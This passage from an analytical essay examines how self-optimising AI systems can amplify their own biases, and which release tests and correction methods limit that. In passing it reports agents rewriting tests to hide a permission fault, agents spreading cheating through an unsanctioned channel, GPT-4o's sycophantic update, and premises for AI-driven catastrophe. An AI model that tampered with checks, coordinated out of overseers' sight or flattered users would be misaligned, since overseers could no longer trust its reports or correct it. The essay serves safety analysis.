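*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite of drift. It placed 400 safety threats at eight different points in a session and found that agents were least safe at the start. Completing five to ten ordinary tasks first made them substantially safer without making them less useful. These tasks belonged to the same session and had no safety-related content, whereas the agents in *The Memory Trap* carried over a habit that was wrong for the new task. Experience may help or harm depending on what the agent learns from it. Even useful lessons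 can interfere with each other as they accumulate, and Pu and colleagues warn that accumulated skills may impair both retrieval and performance.

### Notes compared with retrained weights

Notes can take effect much sooner than Cursor's retraining, which runs every five hours, but only in agents that load them. They are easier to inspect than weights, but reading them isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. Liang and colleagues had a language model compare 599 notes with the user instructions behind them. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instructions, but these ratings didn't consistently predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved material before the agent answers. It caught 97–98% of violations in the two invented offices, but about half of its warnings were false alarms.

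Deleting a note is much simpler than removing a habit from a model's weights, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the permission example, Liang and colleagues found 33 runs in which agents with notes had hidden the fault. In 30 of them, the rewritten test required that an unknown user be able to delete things. If someone later repaired the permission check, that test would fail and make the repair look like a mistake. Deleting the note also leaves any copies held by other agents, which may run on different models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests how well one model's stored experience works for another.

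## What changes when one learner runs in many places at once?

Agents that run on the same checkpoint share every tendency in its weights, even if they never communicate. Running many copies has three separate effects. Every copy repeats the same errors, so a bias reaches more people. If the owner trains on feedback from all the copies together, the training cycle gets shorter. If the copies read each other's output, an error in one can cause errors in others, which can raise the gain.

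A bias in one learner could reach a very large number of people. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users and served over two million businesses. Earlier that year, OpenAI said traffic from outside developers' software exceeded 15 billion tokens a minute. These customers don't all use the same model, so the figures are an upper limit on how far one bias could spread. But if a billion people each asked one question a week, an error in one answer per million would still reach about 1,000 people a week.

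### What pooled feedback speeds up

Suppose 1,000 offices use the same assistant, each collects 100 user reactions a day, and an update needs 100,000 reactions. An office that trained its own copy would wait 1,000 days for each update. If the offices pool their reactions, they have enough after one day, although training and testing still take time. If users everywhere react in the same way, pooling doesn't change how much each update amplifies a bias. For example, if people send hearts when they say goodbye, the assistant learns the same wrong lesson from those hearts, but pooling makes it happen sooner.

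Pooling results protects a learner from bad luck. In the hot stove example, half of the learners abandoned the better option after one bad result. If 1,000 copies each try that option once and pool the results, their average will be 6, give or take 0.2. That is higher than the safe option's 5, so they will keep using the better option. But if one copy goes first and the rest immediately adopt its conclusion, there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 will abandon the better option.

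In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept a similar objection to algorithmic monoculture, the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one type. They agree that a single hiring algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates over those about whom less is known, though they reject most other objections.

### Why averaging removes noise but not a shared bias

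Asking many copies the same question and averaging their answers works well if their errors are unrelated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's tendency to err as the sum of a part that all the models share and a private part. If errors have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the shared part has a variance of ρσ² and the private part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging N answers divides only the private part by N, so

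variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With σ = 10 and N = 1,000, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.3 if the errors are independent, but about 4.5 if ρ = 0.2. At that correlation, ten answers give 5.3, so the other 990 add little. The thousand answers are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about five here. A constant bias would also remain after averaging, so if every copy overestimates by 3 points, the average does too.

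Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether averaging answers from copies of the same model reduces error, using 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They ran each of 15 openly available models in teams of up to thirty copies and measured errors in powers of ten. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors came from mistakes that all its copies shared on a given question. Averaging thirty copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the copies had been independent and unbiased on each question.

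Three rounds of debate between copies removed 93% of their disagreement but left their shared error unchanged, so their agreement afterwards was poor evidence that they were right. Raising the sampling temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the strongest current models.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

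Combining different models helps only if they fail on different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

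This matters for a learner that uses another company's model as its evaluator. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared wrong answers as right.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two unconnected models take a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong 30% of the time, and both are wrong on about 15% of questions, compared with the 9% (0.3²) we would expect if all the questions were equally hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, the correlations that earlier studies had found shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

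But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot looks like a hard question. They acknowledge that this makes monoculture difficult to measure in the very cases where it exists. Someone who uses a second model as a check also cares how often both fail, whatever the reason. The reason matters more when choosing a replacement for that check, because human reviewers might catch a blind spot that only models share but could struggle with a question that is hard for everyone.

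Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting could therefore never exceed 94.8% accuracy on the full set, because no vote can be right when every model is wrong. With only 17 shared failures, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the estimate noticeably.

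Voting can also fall well short of that ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

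Spiro also compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He contrasts this with 0.1–0.3 for people in a crowd. Part of the models' correlation comes from how he measured error, as the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster's error is large and in the same direction, so the comparison with people is reliable only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

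For open-ended requests, the worry is that answers will be too alike, rather than wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Similarity between answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replies that answers to the same request will naturally resemble each other. Even among pairs of such answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so the studies can't show that models' answers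 are more alike than people's. In the reply's own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

Similar wording can also hide different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants appear to standardise the style of code in data science competitions while the competitors' overall approaches remain diverse.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower overall quality

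Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group can make worse decisions after everyone adopts an algorithm more accurate than their own judgement. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own interviewers, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

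Suppose three candidates are worth 20, 10 and 0 points to any employer. Interviewers rank the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire. (It uses the Mallows model, in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 2 for interviewers and 2.17 for the algorithm.)

| This firm uses | If the other firm uses interviewers | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
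|---|---|---|
| Interviewers | 12.41 | 12.29 |
| The algorithm | 12.77 | 12.36 |

Each firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get a hire quality of 12.36 each, although they would have got 12.41 with interviewers. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate interviewers, the second firm might correct the first firm's mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with interviewers.

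The loss here is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, where the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

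One algorithm used in many places could also shut the same people out of all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm.

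Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs. Firms that used the latest models hired the best applicants more reliably than firms that used a random mix, because the latest models' greater accuracy outweighed the higher correlation between their errors.

These hiring models don't learn. If the shared algorithm retrained on the firms' records, its underestimate of candidates both firms had rejected could persist, as the lender's did.

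### When copies read each other's output

An error can also spread between copies through shared notes, code or web pages. Suppose ten agents read each faulty note, and each has a 5% chance of repeating the fault in a note of its own. Each faulty note then leads to 0.5 new ones on average, so a single fault produces an average of two faulty notes in total, including the first (1/(1 − 0.5) = 2). At 20%, each faulty note leads to two more on average, and the number of new ones doubles every round until most agents have the fault. Doubling the number of readers raises the gain (new faulty notes per faulty note) as much as doubling the chance of copying. More readers can therefore make the amplification stronger, as more users did in the lock-in model.

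An inquiry by METR and Redwood Research found that cheating spread among some 1,200 OpenAI agents communicating through an unsanctioned channel, although this did not involve retraining (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Copies can converge even if they don't share a fault at the start. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of interacting language models settled on shared conventions without central coordination.

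### The case for one shared learner

Human institutions aren't independent either. Law schools chase the same ranking, and Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who blame lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment" for failing together when the economy changed. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the middle of Spiro's human range, a crowd of a thousand is worth about five independent judges. A widely used AI should therefore be compared with people whose errors are partly correlated.

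A large deployment also reveals rare faults sooner. An office that makes 1,000 requests a day would encounter a one-in-a-million fault about once every three years. Cursor's Tab model, with 400 million requests a day, would produce about 400 cases of such a fault on the first day. But each user might see only one case and dismiss it, so someone has to collect the reports and recognise the pattern.

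Once the owner finds and fixes a fault, a new checkpoint can repair every copy that uses it. With 1,000 separately trained models, someone would have to look for the fault in each. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when hiring outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking.

Running copies of one learner removes disagreement as an easy warning sign of error. If two models give different answers to a factual question, at least one must be wrong, but copies with the same bias will make the same mistake.

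### When local adaptation breaks the uniformity

Local notes, instructions or training can make copies differ without reducing the error they share. In the earlier example with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the shared part of the variance was 20 and the private part 80. If local changes only add noise and raise the private part to 180, the correlation falls to 0.1, but the average of 1,000 answers still has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and each individual answer is less accurate. A lower correlation is therefore not enough to show that adaptation has helped.

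Letting each copy learn from local results reduces a shared bias if those results expose the error. An assistant that recommends the wrong dose for one hospital's patients could correct itself from that hospital's outcomes, while an average across hospitals might hide the error. But if every site rewards the same proxy, separate learners may drift in the same direction. Customer service agents trained in 1,000 shops could all learn to give unnecessary refunds, because customers everywhere like refunds.

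Incentives may not be enough to make models choose differently from one another. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues found that language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for diverging, whereas people began to diverge. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* itself simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to the models' choices. The models started with an extreme consensus, but whether it lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part.

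## Can correction keep pace with amplification?

A bias with a gain above 1 keeps growing until someone repairs it. If the gain g stays constant during the correction delay D, the loop completes D/τ cycles before the repair takes effect and multiplies the bias by

g^(D/τ)

With g = 1.02 and five-hour cycles, a four-day delay allows about 19 cycles, which multiply the bias by about 1.5, while a thirty-day delay allows 144 cycles, which multiply it by about 17. A loop that updates once a year would usually not update at all in thirty days.

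Owners can shorten the delay before a repair, slow the loop, or lower its gain. At g = 1.02, the bias doubles in 35 cycles, or about a week. Stretching each cycle to ten hours extends the doubling time to about two weeks, as does lowering the gain to 1.01. If the gain falls below 1, the bias levels off however late the repair comes.

The formula stops working when the bias gets large, because a habit that appears in 10% of replies can't become 17 times as common without exceeding 100%. If each cycle instead multiplies the habit's odds by 1.02, as selection by a flawed evaluator can, the habit appears in 66% of replies after thirty days. The gain may also change during that time, for example if users tire of the habit.

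The formula also assumes a fixed delay, although people notice a large bias sooner than a small one. Suppose users start to complain when a fault reaches 5% of replies, and the repair then takes two days. At g = 1.02 the fault grows to about 6% in those two days, whether it took a week or a year to reach 5%. Biases are harder to correct in time if they can grow large, or do serious harm, before anyone notices them.

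### Why a late, strong correction can overshoot

A correction based on old measurements can push a bias past zero. Suppose a learner has a steady bias of 10 points, and an automatic correction removes half of the measured bias every cycle, but the measurements are three cycles old. The measured bias stays at 10 points for the first four cycles, so the correction removes 5 points each time and takes the true bias from 10 to −10. The bias then reaches −12.5, swings back to 15, and continues to swing more widely. Removing a tenth of the measured bias each cycle would instead bring it down to 3 points after eight cycles, without overshooting.

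If the bias also grows by 2% a cycle, the correction must remove more than 2% of the measured bias each cycle to stop the growth, but less than about 44% to avoid ever wider swings. Engineers run the same risk when they change a reward again before they have seen the effect of the last change. For instance, Cursor's engineers wanted Composer to ask fewer clarifying questions, but too strong a penalty could have left it asking none.

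### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

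Automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to please people could do well on both.

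OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Full correction came about four days after the rollout ended. In that time, a loop with Composer's five-hour cycle could complete 19 updates.

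This was a single faulty update, so we can't tell from it whether sycophancy would have grown from one cycle to the next. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The case is more useful as an example of how long correction can take under good conditions. The fault was obvious, a great many people used the model, and OpenAI still had a better version to restore.

### Drift that passes every test

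A less conspicuous habit lasted for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit caused neither a falling test score nor a sudden jump in a training measure, which are the usual signs of a bug. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and by even more after GPT-5.4.

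OpenAI eventually traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for an optional "nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit had also spread to replies outside that personality. OpenAI explained that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. The published figures don't separate this reinforcement from the direct effect of the reward, so they don't show how much the reinforcement amplified the habit.

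The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These repairs came too late for the next model, GPT-5.5, which had the same habit because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins unless they were relevant. When developers start training a model before they understand the faults of the previous one, the delay in correcting those faults can extend into the new model.

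Release tests can miss gradual drift even when they measure the right thing. Suppose a test can detect a 1% fall in quality, and each release is 0.2% worse than the one before. If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, every release passes, and after twenty releases quality has fallen by about 4%. At one release every five hours, that takes about four days. A test that could detect each 0.2% fall would need about 25 times as many test cases.

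Comparing each release with a fixed reference version solves this problem, because the total fall reaches 1% at about the fifth release and the same test can detect a fall of that size. Pu and colleagues recommend testing the first, intermediate and latest versions on the same reference tasks. They also point to a benchmark that scores an unchanged agent repeatedly, which shows how much scores vary by chance. If the grader may have become more lenient, the developer also has to rescore the reference version.

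Drug regulators call this kind of decline bio-creep. Each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, so quality can slip with every approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep for software that diagnoses patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

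In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching places each time. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Comparing each version only with its predecessor allowed both measures to fall well below their starting values.

The first version isn't always the best reference, though. Suppose a learner's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, then falls by 0.2 points with each release. A test that detects a one-point fall from the first version would miss the decline until accuracy reached 79%, five points below the peak. A comparison with the best version so far would catch it at 83%. In the second simulation by Feng and colleagues, proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternately got worse and better. Comparing them only with the first version worked about as badly as approving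 every proposal.

Policies controlled the decline if they required each version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, but these policies were also more cautious. In the second simulation, comparing each version only with its predecessor gave the highest average quality, because that policy used a less strict statistical test. The guarantees behind the cautious policies assume that the patients stay much the same over time. If the ranking of versions keeps changing with the population, old results are of little use in deciding which version to approve next.

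### Brakes that work at machine speed

An automatic pause can take effect before anyone understands a fault, as the five-second pause in futures trading did in 2010. For a self-optimising learner, the simplest version is to stop updating when a monitored measure crosses a limit. The existing bias still affects users, but it stops growing through retraining while people investigate. The pause also has to cover the learner's notes and instructions, or the bias may keep growing through those.

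Automatic rollback restores an earlier checkpoint, which could cut the correction delay from days to hours, but it needs a checkpoint that is free of the fault. After gradual drift, the previous checkpoint is nearly as biased as the current one, and restoring an older one discards more useful learning. False alarms are another problem. If a company releases five checkpoints a day and monitors 20 independent measures, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of releases will set off at least one false alarm, which is nearly one release a day.

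A rollback may also miss part of the fault. Pu and colleagues point out that a correction has to reach every memory, set of weights and running process that inherited the fault, and that some effects outside the system can't be undone. In the Hyperagents experiment, the inherited instruction survived clean tasks, but rounds on tasks that explicitly penalised the flaw removed it in the run tested.

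Staged release limits scale by giving a new checkpoint to, say, 1% of users and waiting before releasing it to the rest. With as much traffic as Cursor's Tab model, even that 1% would produce about four cases a day of a one-in-a-million fault. Waiting two days for the results adds at least two days to each cycle, unless the company trains the next version in the meantime. The method works only if someone monitors a measure that would reveal the fault. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the results encouraged it to go ahead.

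Human data that the model hasn't influenced can lower the gain itself. If such data make up a share h of each update's training data and reduce the inherited bias in proportion, the gain falls from g to g(1 − h). At g = 1.02, a share of just over 2% is enough to bring the gain below 1. At a gain of 2.1, the rough estimate from Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the share would have to exceed 52%. Old human data can go out of date, and people who use the model every day may no longer provide uninfluenced data. A company therefore has to set some human data aside early and keep collecting more from people who haven't used the model.

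A limit on the size of each update prevents exponential growth. If each update can make a habit at most 0.1 points more common, thirty days of five-hour cycles can add at most 14.4 points. But a developer can't set such a limit for a habit that nobody measures. A general limit on how much the model's outputs change would still allow small changes, such as an extra mention of a goblin. Small changes in one direction also add up, so limiting the total distance from a fixed checkpoint is safer, although this eventually restricts useful learning too.

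### A budget for accepting bad updates

Chance can also let bad updates through. Many self-improving agents try a change to their own instructions and keep it if their score on a small test goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, where a researcher tests many ideas on the same data and keeps whichever look significant.

In one experiment, a language model proposed edits to the instructions of small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. No large improvement was available. An agent that kept every edit raising its score on 40 problems accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, but 72–100% of them showed no real improvement in a separate check. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

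PACE requires stronger evidence. The old and new versions of the agent answer the same questions, and a running total starts at 1. If only the new version gets a question right, the total rises by half, and if only the old version does, the total halves. When the two are equally good, the average total stays at 1 (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1). By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The agent keeps the new version only if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions that only the new version gets right. In the same experiment, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

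This rule is also much less likely to let a gradual decline through. A release that is 0.2% worse can easily pass a test that rejects only significant falls, but it has at most a 5% chance of passing one that requires evidence of an improvement.

That 5% applies to each candidate separately. A learner that tries 100 useless changes could accept five on average, and at one candidate every five hours it would try that many in three weeks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a limit for the whole series. In one version of its method, SGM, the kth candidate has an error allowance of 5%/[k(k + 1)]. Because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to 1, the allowances add up to no more than 5%, and so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%, however long the series.

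The table shows how many wins in a row a candidate would need if both methods used PACE's running total.

| Candidate | Allowance in PACE | Wins needed | Allowance in SGM | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 8 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 10th | 5% | 8 | 0.045% | 19 |
| 100th | 5% | 8 | 0.0005% | 31 |

Wu and colleagues tested SGM in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. A quick screening test accepted at least one change without a real improvement in 76.5% of the runs, while SGM never did. The learner also solved slightly more tasks by the end with SGM (77.7% compared with 75.8%), but SGM needed about nine times as many comparisons. A fixed 5% allowance for each candidate did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons, so this simulation gives no reason to prefer a budget for the whole series.

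In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from just under 4% to 0.2% or less. Almost all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect rather than harmful ones, and the learner ended up worse off because SGM accepted fewer useful changes. SGM had a 29% chance of accepting one small improvement with a 5% allowance, but only a 5% chance with the tenth candidate's allowance. The only demonstration on real training covered two updates to an image classifier, and SGM accepted one of them.

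A permanent budget may also stop learning. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence for each candidate has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an endless series of candidates. To keep improving, a learner would need ever stronger evidence. One of the medical policies avoids this by limiting wrong approvals within a recent period, so old tests eventually stop counting against the budget. This lets learning continue but gives up the lifetime guarantee.

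SGM's guarantee depends on a fixed goal, fresh evidence collected after the candidate is final, and an evaluator that the learner can't alter. PACE reuses its small test set, and ZayxShawn proves the 5% limit for each decision but not for the whole loop. Pu and colleagues describe another method, REUSE, which can use one test set repeatedly because it tells the learner only whether each change was accepted. Ten such yes-or-no answers can form at most 1,024 sequences, so REUSE can divide its error allowance among them.

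None of these methods can correct a misleading measure. If users provide the scores and the learner changes what users like, the goal is no longer fixed. PACE or SGM might well have accepted the sycophantic GPT-4o update if user approval had been the measure, because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy to its release tests. Software can now check every new version for sycophancy, but people still have to recognise an unfamiliar fault before they can write a test for it.

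## Could such a loop cause a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means harm on a vast scale that people can't reverse afterwards. The faults that AI companies have had to repair so far fell well short of that. For a self-optimising learner to cause a catastrophe by amplifying its own biases, four things would have to be true:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI.
2. Some harmful bias has a gain above 1 from one generation of models to the next.
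3. Correction comes too late.
4. The systems hold enough power for the harm to be irreversible.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 41% chance. At 50% each, the combined chance is about 6%. Fairly modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce very different levels of worry. Some routes to catastrophe don't require all four premises. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without any help from AI.

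### How much AI research AI systems now do

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

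The first premise already holds if collaborating with people counts as doing the work, but not if AI has to lead. Nothing in the index yet runs without people. The trend is steep, though the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

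Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, but people still mostly chose the goals. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

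Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, decided whether Claude or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It preferred Claude's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, the figures are better evidence that Claude improved than of how it compares with people overall.

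Salib disputes the first premise for a different reason. Nobody has a reliable way to make a more capable system share its creator's goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that this gives an AI system the same reason people have to avoid building a stronger successor. The argument applies to a system that has goals and acts to protect them. It offers little reassurance about a system like Composer, which changes because its owner's software retrains it every few hours.

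### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI systems could do most of the research without making progress accelerate, because discoveries tend to get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

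r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually improves algorithms. They estimate it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
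- c is the number of points that better algorithms add, about 6.5 for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

With r = 1 and c = 6.5, the condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, so each index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the required 15%.

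This is a loop gain of roughly 0.56. An improvement from outside the loop would eventually grow to about 2.3 times its original size (1/(1 − 0.56)) and then stop growing. Feedback that strong would be valuable to a company, but it couldn't sustain an acceleration.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each new point has probably been rising.

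The result also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, from 2026, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their own 9%. Research effort may be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

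Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by a different method. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio, R, is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Rapid progress is poor evidence that R has passed 1, because more money and computing power can speed up research without changing the ratio. Even with very fast research, the growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to reach a successor model. This limit has the same form as the growth rate of a bias in the gain model, ln(g)/τ.

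In Burtsev's theoretical model, a group of companies can also cross the threshold when none of them would alone. If each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, their combined ratio is 1.1. In the model, progress within one research approach eventually becomes so difficult that the ratio falls below 1 again. Burtsev presents the model's scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts.

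Sceptics of explosive acceleration emphasise such limits. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can't head towards infinity unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the obstacles as structural and unlikely to disappear with faster model development. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Research also can't more than double the speed of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency.

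The wider argument does not depend on an explosion, however. METR criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. If faster research cut the interval between generations from six months to one month, any bias passed from one generation to the next would build up six times as fast.

### Which biases pass from one generation to the next

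Capability and bias have separate gains, and testing makes those gains differ. Suppose a company trains several candidate models and uses test scores to choose which one helps to build the next generation. A bias that lowers the scores tends to disappear, because the company chooses candidates without it, while a bias that raises the scores spreads. A bias that doesn't affect the scores is passed on unchanged, with a gain of 1.

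A bias of this last kind can become large without meeting the second premise. When g is exactly 1, the gain model reduces to

b(t) = b(0) + s·t

If each generation adds one point of new bias, the total reaches 20 points after 20 generations. That takes ten years at two generations a year, but only 20 months at one a month. The second premise is therefore stronger than it needs to be to justify concern, provided that something keeps adding bias in the same direction.

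Many biases will probably level off, because a bias of that size should eventually damage something that tests measure. A coding model that cuts more and more corners, for example, should at some point start to fail. This argument is weaker for behaviour that appears only outside tests, or for a mistake that the test's author also makes.

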